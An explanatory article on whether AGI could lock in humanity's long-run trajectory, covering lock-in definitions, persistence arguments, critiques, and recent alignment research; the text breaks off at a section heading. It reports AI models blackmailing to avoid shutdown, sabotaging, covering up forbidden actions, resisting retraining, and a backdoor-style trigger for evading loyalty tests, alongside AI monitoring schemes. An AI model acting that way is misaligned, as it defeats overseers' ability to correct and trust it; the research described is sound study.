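# Whether artificial general intelligence could steer humanity's long-run future

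## What would it mean to steer the long-run future, and why is AI singled out?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that its arrival could set the course of civilisation for thousands or even millions of years, either because someone would use it to fix that course or because control would pass to the AI systems. Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument. The disagreement is partly verbal, because writers use "steering" and "lock-in" to mean different things.

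That definition of AGI comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long study by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The word "cheaply" matters in it as much as "well". If an AI could do a soldier's work but cost ten times a soldier's pay, rulers would keep their soldiers and go on depending on their loyalty. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the three authors make their case without it. (Some critics of AI governance doubt that AGI is a usable concept at all.)

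Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Developers usually have to train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system can do well on that measure without achieving the intended goal. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, imagine a law-enforcement system that is trained to lower reported crime and learns to suppress complaints.

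### Trajectories, and who changes them

A civilisation's trajectory is its course over the very long run, including who holds power and which values guide it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, gives this a simple mathematical form. He plots v(t), the value humanity realises at each moment, against time. The value of the whole future is then the area under the curve from now until humanity's end at time τ:

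$$V=\int_0^\tau v(t)\,dt$$

The value of an intervention is the area between the old curve and the new one. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so a small, lasting rise in the curve can outweigh a large one that fades within a century. The method assumes that value at different times can be added up, and Ord accepts that it leaves out any part of morality that does not concern value, such as unbreakable rules.

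Steering means deliberately changing humanity's trajectory in a lasting way. Prehistoric hunters who drove large animals to extinction changed the world permanently, but they did not steer it, because none of them intended to.

Much of the writing on this subject comes from longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. They start from the premises that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can make their lives go better. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of the best-known longtermist book, replies that these premises don't establish the conclusion. The same premises hold for philosophers: they count, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody concludes that philosophers are a key moral priority. Whether AGI could steer the future doesn't depend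 on whether this objection succeeds, since someone who doesn't care about the far future can still ask whether a dictator with AGI might rule until the year one million.

People conflate three claims about how AI could shape the long-run future. The first is that humans will use AI to steer it. For example, a small group could use AI to find and suppress opponents and keep a totalitarian regime in power. The second is that AI systems will steer it themselves, by pursuing their own goals with enough power to impose them. The third is that nobody might steer it, and that states and firms will adopt AI because their rivals do, until the world settles into a course that no person or machine chose. *What is lock-in*, a paper from Formation Research, similarly separates "AI-enabled" from "AI-led" outcomes and deliberate outcomes from accidental ones.

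The distinctions matter because evidence for one claim can count against another. Better alignment makes an AI more obedient, which helps any human who wants to steer the future and makes a takeover by the AI less likely. But it does not remove competition. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a future in which digital people (computer simulations of humans) come under pressure to edit their own preferences to become ever more productive. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

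### Two definitions of lock-in

Lock-in is the usual term for when a trajectory stops being open. Ord (2020) uses it in *The precipice* to explain existential catastrophe, which he describes as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote a definition from the same book, in which lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

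Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer to define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. They mean the uncertainty of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats as random only what is effectively unpredictable, such as the weather. If they meant the uncertainty of forecasters alive at the time, a lock-in would occur whenever a forecaster learned something. Value lock-in is the special case where all powerful actors come to hold values from a much narrower range than before, with very little chance that any of them will ever leave that range.

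The definitions give different results for a council that governs the world with the help of AGI. The council can amend its charter at any meeting by a simple majority, and nobody could stop it, but its members do not age, and they are practically certain to go on liking the charter. The charter does not look locked in by Ord's test, because the council could rewrite it, but it plainly is by the uncertainty test, because the council almost certainly won't. For the council's subjects, however, change is almost impossible, so for them the charter is locked in by Ord's test too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar complaint that the test depends on first deciding which beings have which options, and that this gets hard when somebody has designed the beings to dislike certain changes.

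They admit that their own definition puts a dictator's hasty decree in the same class as the settled view of a society that has argued for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. The difference hardly matters when asking how long an outcome lasts, but it matters a great deal when asking whether anyone had the right to bring it about.

Stability alone is not enough to define lock-in. *What is lock-in* requires only that a feature stay the same for a long time, so the Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza both qualify. It accepts this and sets such cases aside as harmless. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks the uncertainty definition is the best available but points out that no clear line separates "notable" uncertainty from the ordinary kind. He instead uses the concept of persistent path-dependence, which has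 three parts: the effect could easily have gone otherwise, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and it changes the expected value of the future. For example, if either the United States or China became the world's dominant power after the creation of aligned superintelligence, the regime might change beyond recognition over the following millennia, but which country it had been could still affect how well things went.

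### Significance, persistence, contingency

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* contains a formula for the long-run value of an event, and MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give it exact definitions. Take some event and some feature of the world that it affects. Let T be how long the feature lasts given the event, and let ΔT and ΔV be the differences the event makes to the feature's duration and to its total value. Then

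- significance = ΔV/ΔT, the average value per unit of the time the event adds
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT/T, the share of the duration that is due to the event

and the product of the three is ΔV.

Their example has four periods, in which the feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value if present. The feature is present in all four periods if the event happens, but only in periods 2 and 3 otherwise. Persistence is therefore 4, and contingency is 1/2 because the event adds two of the four periods. Those two periods contribute 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance, the average per added period, is 9/2. Multiplying the three gives 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, the total value added. The formula is true by definition, since T and ΔT cancel, but it is useful for making people estimate separately three things they tend not to distinguish.

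Contingency is the easiest of these to forget. Edison's invention of the light bulb had little of it, because somebody else would probably have invented it soon after. Plant makes the same point about the book's main historical example, the abolition of slavery. If we generously assume that the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it would otherwise have ended, and that the world then stays free of it for a million years, persistence is a million years and contingency is 0.0003. Their product is 300 years of freedom, which is a magnificent achievement but makes no difference to the world in the year one million.

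MacAskill and colleagues warn that, under uncertainty, one cannot apply the formula by estimating an average for each factor and multiplying the averages. Suppose an institution is worth one unit a year. There is an even chance that it will last 1,000 years and would have done so without your help, and an even chance that it will last ten years, but only because of you. Your expected contribution is five units. Multiplying average persistence (505 years) by average contingency (1/2) gives about 252, which is roughly fifty times too high. The method overstates a person's influence when the things that last longest are those that would have happened anyway.

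The definitions also work poorly when an event improves something without prolonging it. If a world government is bound to form and last, and the event only makes it twice as good, then ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. For such cases, the paper offers a variant that defines significance as V/T and contingency as ΔV/V. If the event raises the government's value over four periods from 15 units to 30, it scores 7.5 × 4 × 1/2 = 15, equal to the gain in value. Much of what people hope to do about AGI, such as influencing which values go into it, would likewise improve something without prolonging it.

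### How the idea developed

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a note by the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in a journal in 2006, defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be one. Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might produce a singleton. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and added that it might be "perpetually stable". He was mainly interested in problems, such as arms races, that only a singleton might be able to solve.

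In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed an adjustment to Bostrom's case for prioritising existential risk, arguing that smaller changes to civilisation's path might also matter enormously if they lasted. Ord credits Beckstead and Bostrom, both writing that year, with the picture of civilisation as a point moving through a space whose dimensions include technological capacity, coordination and wisdom. Ord's 2020 book placed an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form, alongside extinction and permanent collapse. In 2022 MacAskill focused on values. He suggested that civilisation can still be changed but may soon become fixed, and that AGI is a main reason for this. The following year Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in detail that AGI-run institutions could feasibly keep to their goals for millions of years, but left open whether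 this was likely.

The most recent work, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), breaks with Bostrom's priority more openly. It describes a case in which a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse at every later time. If extinction counts as zero, the expected value of the future is 0.99 of its full value without the government and 0.95 with it. Somebody following Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would choose the government despite its lower expected value. The paper proposes aiming to avoid bad lock-ins and to improve any that do occur.

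### Why AI

Plant found no historical example in MacAskill's book that convincingly combined significance, persistence and contingency, and thought the claim that AGI makes our own time different sounded "worryingly like special pleading". Anyone who singles out AI therefore has to explain what would change.

Clarke and Whittlestone argue that competitive pressure has so far shaped history more than anyone's deliberate plans. Japan's rulers, for example, largely did without firearms for over two centuries, but took them up again after 1853 because the threat of Western colonisation left them little choice. Advanced AI might reduce that pressure, for instance by helping rivals make commitments they can trust, and so let some people shape the future according to their values. It might also take away whatever chance humans have of controlling the future.

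Clarke and Whittlestone look for lasting effects in four areas besides values. In science, AI could speed up both the elimination of disease and the design of pathogens, and they don't say which would dominate. On cooperation and conflict, they lean towards pessimism because they saw more investment in capabilities that make war likelier, such as finding hidden nuclear launchers, than in tools for negotiation. They found many ways AI could concentrate power and wealth (for example, if machines did nearly all the work, the owners of capital would control the future) but little analysis of how long the concentration would last. The fourth area is epistemic, meaning how a society produces information and decides what to believe. A public that no longer trusts any source may handle the next pandemic badly, whatever its values are.

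The survey dates from 2022 and relies on the language model GPT-3 for its examples. By the end of 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fall short of AGI, which would have to match any particular human at every task, at no greater cost.

### Four conditions

Steering the long-run future through AGI requires three things. First, the effects must persist for a meaningful part of civilisation's span, not just for a reign or a century. Second, some actor, human or artificial, must have enough control to bring the change about and defend it against rivals. A course set by competition does not meet this condition, however long it lasts. Third, the actor must have some idea whether the distant results will be good or bad. Without that foresight, it is in the position of the prehistoric hunters, and the predictable effect of its choices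 may shrink to nothing as good and bad consequences become impossible to tell apart in advance.

Authority is needed only if the steering is to be rightful. A dictator could have full persistence, control and foresight and still have no right to decide for everyone else, let alone for people not yet born. The arguments for singling out AI mostly concern persistence and control, though better forecasting might help somewhat with foresight. But no increase in an AI's capabilities gives it or its owner the right to choose on humanity's behalf.

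## Could an AI-run institution keep the same goals for millions of years?

Persistence is the first of the four conditions, and for some years the claim that AGI could bring it about had little support. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) listed lock-in among the weakest points of his series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century. He could cite only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not a thorough technical report. Parts of an unfinished report by Riedel later went into Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, a much more detailed attempt to show that an institution run by AI could keep its goals.

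The paper makes three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

1. People could preserve very detailed descriptions of values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those goals, competently and faithfully, until something outside stopped them or the goals themselves called for an end.
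3. If most of the leading economic and military powers jointly founded an institution of this kind and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

These claims are about what is feasible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say little about how likely any of it is. They acknowledge that hardly anyone might want an institution that its own founders could not later change, though they think some people would. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments. With AGI, he might have been able to prevent this.

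They also give a more general reason to expect eventual stability. If the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. A yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up to more than 99.99% over ten thousand years. This assumes that the yearly chance doesn't shrink. But they reply that if it did shrink permanently to almost nothing, that would suggest that something about the world had already become stable.

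No institution has kept the same goals for anywhere near that long. Foreign powers overthrow regimes, as the Allies did Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders die and their successors want something different, which the economist Bryan Caplan considers by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. New technology favours new values, as when farming brought people together in large groups and made hierarchy more acceptable. Soldiers also change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a world government staffed by AI could remove all these causes of change, but it would probably have to remove them together. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that ending ageing alone would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

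### Storing a goal without losing any of it

A written constitution is a poor record of what its drafters wanted. It contains a few thousand words, and later generations have to guess how the drafters would have applied them to things they never imagined. Readers of the Bible who want to know what it implies about gene editing, for example, can't ask the people who wrote it and have to infer an answer from the text.

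A stored mind could answer such questions. If whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer) becomes possible, the founders could leave copies of themselves behind. If it doesn't, they could spend years explaining their goal to an AGI, working through difficult cases, and then store that AGI with extensive data about themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would work for a wide range of goals, such as always making civilisation's decisions democratically, preventing anyone from using certain weapons, having everybody revere a particular religion, or doing whatever some group of people would have wanted. It would not work for every goal, because some values include an objection to being locked in.

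A digital mind is a long string of bits, and engineers know how to protect bits from errors. The simplest method is to store each bit several times and use the majority value. If errors occur in the copies independently, the chance that they change the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies rises. Better codes give the same protection with much less extra storage. Computation also needs protection, which engineers can provide by running each step on several machines and using the most common result. The redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a billion steps to a billion billion doubles it.

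A reader of the paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much longer a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would have to be to keep the chance of any error in a billion years below 1%. Finnveden took a published failure rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumed that once a day the computer resets each bit to the value held by most of its copies.

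- With one copy of each bit, a given bit has only a 0.4% chance of surviving the billion years.
- With three copies a given bit is almost certain to survive, but a petabyte has so many bits that there would still be around a million errors.
- With five copies there is a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte comes through intact.

Earthquakes and careless staff can ruin a whole data centre, so the scheme uses five separate sites. Each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy and gets a replacement within a day. The chance that at least one site always has a working copy over a billion years is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites requires 25 times the original storage. The scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and new hardware throughout, though the institution would need that anyway.

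The same reader pointed out that a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for backups might lose out to one that didn't. Finnveden agreed that backing up everything this way would be a heavy burden, but said the burden would be small if only a few crucial files were backed up, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

### Eleven copies and one common cause

All of this arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. A smaller example shows how much depends on that.

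Suppose an institution stores its founding goals in eleven places. Each copy has a 1% chance per year of going bad, independently of the rest, and at the end of the year engineers restore every copy to whatever the majority contains. The goals are lost only if six or more copies go bad in the same year. The chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{11-k}\approx 4.4\times 10^{-10}$$

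which comes to about 0.04% over a million years. A single copy would more likely than not be gone within seventy years. The repairs matter too, because without them bad copies would pile up, and after about seventy years the majority would be as likely to be bad as good.

If a single cause struck all eleven copies at once, and did so once in a million years on average, the chance of it happening at least once in a given million years would be 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. This chance doesn't depend on the number of copies, so eleven thousand would be no safer from it than eleven. To bring the risk down to 1%, the institution would have to make the common cause a hundred times rarer.

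Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that if a meteor hits a computer, no way of arranging the data inside will save it. Once the institution has spread copies of its data around the world, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. Most of the rest of their argument amounts to looking for common causes of failure and trying to show that the institution could make each of them rare enough.

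Natural disasters are the easiest threat to deal with. The paper cites Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of killing everyone or causing a collapse without recovery. That averages once in a million years, the same rate as in the example, so an institution as fragile as humanity would face the same 63% chance of ruin. An AI civilisation should be much sturdier, partly because germs can't infect machines. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly because the dust blocks sunlight and crops fail, but machines with nuclear power or a few years' stored energy could wait for the sky to clear. An asteroid big enough to melt the Earth's surface would still be a threat, but such impacts are far rarer, and a prepared civilisation could probably deflect the object. In one to two billion years the ageing Sun will kill all complex life on Earth, and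 the institution would need to move part of itself to other solar systems before then.

### An easier kind of alignment

Even with a perfect record of its goals, the institution needs AI systems that will act on them, so it depends on alignment. Nobody yet knows how to align AGI, but "AGI and Lock-in" argues that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an AI system aligned if it generally finds good ways to achieve the institution's goal and fails only by accident, never by choosing to do harm. The institution can tolerate accidents because it has backups of everything, but deliberate sabotage by a capable system could destroy it. They then give three reasons why the founders' task is easier than the one alignment researchers usually set themselves. First, the founders don't have to control a superintelligence, because AI of roughly human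 ability would be enough. Second, their AI can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution (one with uncontested military and economic power) can ban any faster, unaligned rivals. Third, the AI's values don't have to match the founders' exactly. A founder might well prefer a single small error to leaving the job to many generations of human heirs, each of whom will get it slightly wrong.

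They also think AI could eventually be a more reliable servant than any human. People care about status, sex and survival as well as their employer's goals. Developers could test an AI in thousands of simulated emergencies, and perhaps read its thoughts directly. Emulations of loyal humans would be less suitable, because each copy might put its own happiness first and the copies could fight each other.

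The argument about expense holds only once the institution is dominant. Until then, its AI has to compete with everybody else's, and developers racing a rival can't take years to study each system before they use it. The authors acknowledge this in the forum discussion, where they say that their methods are not suggestions for solving alignment in a realistic situation with limited time, which "still seems like a hard problem".

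One reader there was puzzled that the paper describes a danger that arises if alignment succeeds, and a remedy that consists largely of switching systems off and on again, when people who worry about AI usually say that alignment will fail and that nobody will be able to switch a misaligned system off. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that life would probably not go on as usual if alignment failed. They expect that if people keep building more AI systems, and more capable ones, without learning to align them, misaligned AI will end up ruling the world, unless people agree not to build such systems at all.

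That is a good reply to anyone who hopes failed alignment would keep the future open for humans. But it doesn't show that the AI systems in charge would be stable, a question the paper explicitly leaves out. AI systems that could not align their own successors might have as much trouble with goal drift as human dynasties have had.

### Resets and supervision

An AI that starts out loyal may not stay loyal, because it has to keep learning about the world. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, something it learns may change them. Error correction can't prevent this value drift, because it repairs accidental changes to stored data, not changes made by the AI's own learning.

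The institution's main remedy for drift is to boot up an AI in its original state when a difficult decision comes up, and tell it only what it needs to know. What the AI is told could influence its answer, so the institution would start several copies, brief each one differently, and have them debate the decision. For routine jobs that don't need a long memory, it would keep resetting its AI workers to a well-tested state.

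Some jobs need a long memory. An AI engineer might have to think about a problem for months, which it couldn't do if its memory were reset every evening. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having copies of the AI that spend much less time on the problem approve every insight or design before anyone uses it. These copies might not be able to tell whether each decision is the best one, but they only have to stop the disastrous ones.

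The institution would also test its AI systems for loyalty, for instance by simulating a coup and watching what they do. An AI that suspects a test may behave well only until the test ends, but testers at least as clever as the AI should notice and remove any clue that would give the test away. A disloyal AI could still get past them by deciding to behave well until it sees the prime factors of some enormous number. It could check the factors by multiplying them together, but testers who can't factor the number can't fake the signal. The paper suggests supervising any system whenever it meets an input that the testers could not have produced, and also using tools that show what it is thinking. The tools are less certain to work, because future systems may be harder to understand than present ones. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution could eventually make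 its AI highly transparent if it were willing to choose the AI partly for transparency and spend heavily on analysing it.

If all of this fails, the institution can stop its AI systems from thinking about anything that might change their values. It could halt philosophy first, then technology and social change if that were not enough. A society in which nothing new happens will rarely face a question its founders did not foresee. But if the institution halts technology too early, it might never develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun destroys the planet.

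The claim that people could lock in many *different* sets of values also faces a philosophical problem, because there may be moral truths that anyone who thinks hard enough will discover. If so, the paper concedes, all the institutions that keep thinking might eventually behave in much the same way, and only those that refused to think could keep their distinctive values.

### Defending it

A dominant institution could give every important job to AI, including those in farming, power generation and the army. Human opponents could then no longer harm it by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and it could watch for attacks.

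As an extreme case, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine a separate loyal AI watching each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight high-end chips, which together probably do at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times that year's world economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 300 every decade, and a hundredfold drop would cut the cost to about 7% of that output. AGI would probably also make the world much richer.

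They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from escaping into space, where they could found a competing civilisation. It could let people complain freely, because its essential supporters would be machines, which complaints wouldn't sway. It could even hold votes and change its policies in response.

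One remaining weakness is that an AI watcher may not understand what a much cleverer unaligned AI is doing, so the institution would have to keep its own AI at the cutting edge or ban anything better. Another is cybersecurity, which the authors say is their main uncertainty about worldwide destruction. A hack that would do only local damage in a divided world might do worldwide damage in a centralised one. Such a hack would be a common cause of failure for the eleven copies, and spreading them around the planet would not protect them if they all ran the same software.

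### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about storage and defence solid, but they are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability in those areas, but they can't show that they have found every way an AI's values might change. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

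They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since an institution could last that long without leaving the planet. Billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and physics might hold surprises over such periods. Setting aliens aside, they still think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support giving its possibility at least a 20% probability. These are probabilities that somebody *could* build such a society, and the probability that somebody will may be far lower.

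The founders could start with an institution that was likely to last a few decades, use that time to make it last for centuries, and decide on its values as they went along. This makes lock-in easier to begin, but it also gives the founders less control over the result. Tomasik (2020), in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, is unsure whether advanced civilisations will preserve their goals, and adds that even if one does, its goals may by then have drifted far from ours. Medieval peasants would have been horrified by much of what people now value. If our values keep changing like that until somebody locks them in, people alive today may have very little influence on the outcome, even if it lasts for a trillion years.

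### Does living forever mean staying the same?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who expect lock-in overstate the importance of immortality. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) reviews MacAskill's book, but its objections also apply to AI-run institutions. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it also changes and "consistently rots". Hanson says that to believe AGI would be different, one must assume its values will sit in a separate module, unaffected by everything else it learns, and he sees many good reasons to doubt that.

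The paper's system of resets and supervisors is meant for AI whose values are tangled up with its other thoughts. In the forum discussion, the authors explain that if the values were in a separate module, the institution could protect the file that contained them and would have little need for the resets and supervisors. The system also answers most of Hanson's examples. A firm changes partly because its founders leave and new people bring other ideas, and no firm has been able to reset its whole staff to how they were when it opened.

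Software is a harder case for them, because people can restore an old program perfectly but still eventually discard it. In another essay, *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains that as customers, hardware and features change, programmers patch the program haphazardly, and separate parts come to depend on one another. Each change takes more work than the last, until it is easier to start again. Legal systems seem to him to decay in the same way, and occasionally an emperor such as Justinian has to order the whole code simplified. He notes that firms grow more slowly as they age, though they don't seem to die at a higher rate. He later added a 2023 study that found premodern states also decayed with time.

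Resets don't solve this problem. The original version of an AI would have the right goals, but it would be thousands of years out of date, and each update would be another patch. An institution that stopped the world from changing would not need patches, which may be why the authors are most confident about a civilisation that stagnates. On the other hand, programs and firms disappear largely because somebody replaces them with something better. A dominant institution would prevent this, so it might grow rigid and inefficient but still rule for a very long time. Hanson asks whether a world government would rot, but doesn't claim to know.

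Finally, he argues that even a power that controlled the whole Earth would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so it is wrong to say its control would last forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens are the most likely to disrupt a lock-in over such periods. Neither side suggests that aliens would interfere in the next few million years, which is long enough for most of the worries about lock-in to apply.

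### A mistake that every copy makes

A more serious objection came up on the forum. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems comes across an argument that a new kind of matter would produce pleasure twice as efficiently as the old kind. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in how all the civilisation's AI systems reason, so they all accept it and from then on produce something other than pleasure.

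This is a form of the common cause from the worked example, and the hardest one to correct. The stored goal is undamaged, and the AI systems believe they are following it. A majority vote among them wouldn't catch the mistake because they all make it, and a reset wouldn't fix it because the original version had the same flaw. The institution could make the systems' mistakes somewhat more independent by using many different designs. But those systems may also interpret the founders' wishes differently, and the institution would then need a way to decide which interpretation was right.

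The authors broadly agreed with the objection. A civilisation that wanted to keep thinking could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems check the arguments. Their best guess was that a competent and open-minded civilisation would get things right in the end. They were more pessimistic about civilisations that were strongly attached to their current views. They said such a civilisation would have to be "unreasonably conservative", with most of its AI sticking narrowly to its jobs, a few systems working on engineering, and none doing anything that looked like ethics. They added that this seemed a bad idea.

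The objector replied that a civilisation might not be able to stop philosophy and keep engineering, because new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely. The objector also doubted that feasibility was the right question, because if the only way to lock something in wastes 99% of what the universe could have been worth, that loss matters more than the fact that somebody could do it.

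The end of philosophy would certainly put off founders who care about how valuable the universe could become. It would deter a ruler much less if he mainly wants to stay in power, and he might see it as an advantage. So the objection counts more against the lasting success of subtle and ambitious goals than of crude ones, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to use lock-in for good.

### Would the great powers ever agree?

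Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, challenges a premise that the technical discussion mostly takes for granted. The third claim in *AGI and Lock-in* starts from an agreement among "a large majority of the world's economic and military powers". He says such an agreement would be close to world peace. He finds it utopian to expect the great powers to choose peace just when climate change is putting them under increasing strain, and he thinks the whole argument for value lock-in depends on their doing so.

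This is a fair point about likelihood, and the authors think agreement is a much bigger obstacle than money. They speculate that AGI might help. Rival states often fail to make a deal because neither can trust the other to keep it. With AGI, they could design AI systems to pursue their compromise and give those systems the weapons to enforce it. This would work only if each side could make sure that the systems were not secretly loyal to the other, so it assumes much of the progress on transparency that the authors are unsure about.

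But Schliesser overstates how much depends on the agreement. The argument about defence requires the institution to be dominant, but it doesn't matter how the institution became dominant. A single state that won a decisive lead in AI could perhaps reach the same position without anyone's agreement, and the result would not be world peace in any ordinary sense.

A dominant power might also never emerge. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested in 2025 that several immortal institutions with conflicting values would bring natural selection back. They might fight until one wiped out another, and some might create successors with different values from their own, so the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. In the earlier forum discussion, the authors had already conceded that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in. They thought it might also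 lead to lock-in, if the rivals eventually agreed on a compromise, or if each made itself stable and then left the others alone. They did not argue for this at length, and admitted that they believed it partly because it sounded plausible and they had heard no great argument for anything else.

Stable rivals would be most likely if defending territory turned out to be much easier than attacking it. If attack is easier, each power has to keep adapting to whatever the others invent, as Japan had to after 1853.

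## Do today's AI systems show that values can be fixed or entrenched?

Nobody has built an institution like the one Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, but researchers can use today's AI systems to test parts of the argument that values could persist. Some have tested whether developers can give a model values that hold up in new situations, and whether a model keeps to an assigned goal over a long task. Others have looked for signs that chatbots are making human opinion more uniform, which could entrench some values without anyone planning it. The longest of these studies covers about a year, and companies replace their models within months, so the studies are better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how long its effects would last.

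### Training values into a model

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given fictional opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, it took them 22% of the time on average.

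The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down very similar temptations, but this only lowered the rate to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. They also tried training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In this form, 3 million tokens (fragments of words) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of temptations. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

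An AI that had to apply its founders' goals for centuries would keep facing situations that nobody had trained it for, so how well its training carries over to new situations matters more than its score on any one test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The team also checked whether the effect would survive further training. They gave a smaller model documents about Claude's values and then put it through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The improvement lasted and even grew. But this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so it is unclear what would have happened if the rewards had conflicted with the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods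 would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating. Some of the good behaviour also seems to belong to the character called Claude and not to the whole model, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

Seven months later the same company published a less hopeful assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update*. In it, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were picking out the methods that worked best. But a ruler who wanted to preserve a goal for a million years would need a method that worked nearly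 everywhere, and nobody has demonstrated one.

Models are also getting harder to check by reading the reasoning they write out. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. So commercial development has partly moved away from the transparency that an AI-run institution would want, though Anthropic's team is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. An Anthropic researcher writing as evhub thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

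Developers can also remove values they have put into a model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents retrained models to reduce known faults such as deception or flattery. Each agent proposed a method for one fault and trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

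If half an hour of training can noticeably change how a model behaves, its values will last only as long as the people who control its training want to keep them. But researchers have seen models resist retraining that would change their values, so those people may not always be able to change them.

### Keeping to a goal over a long task

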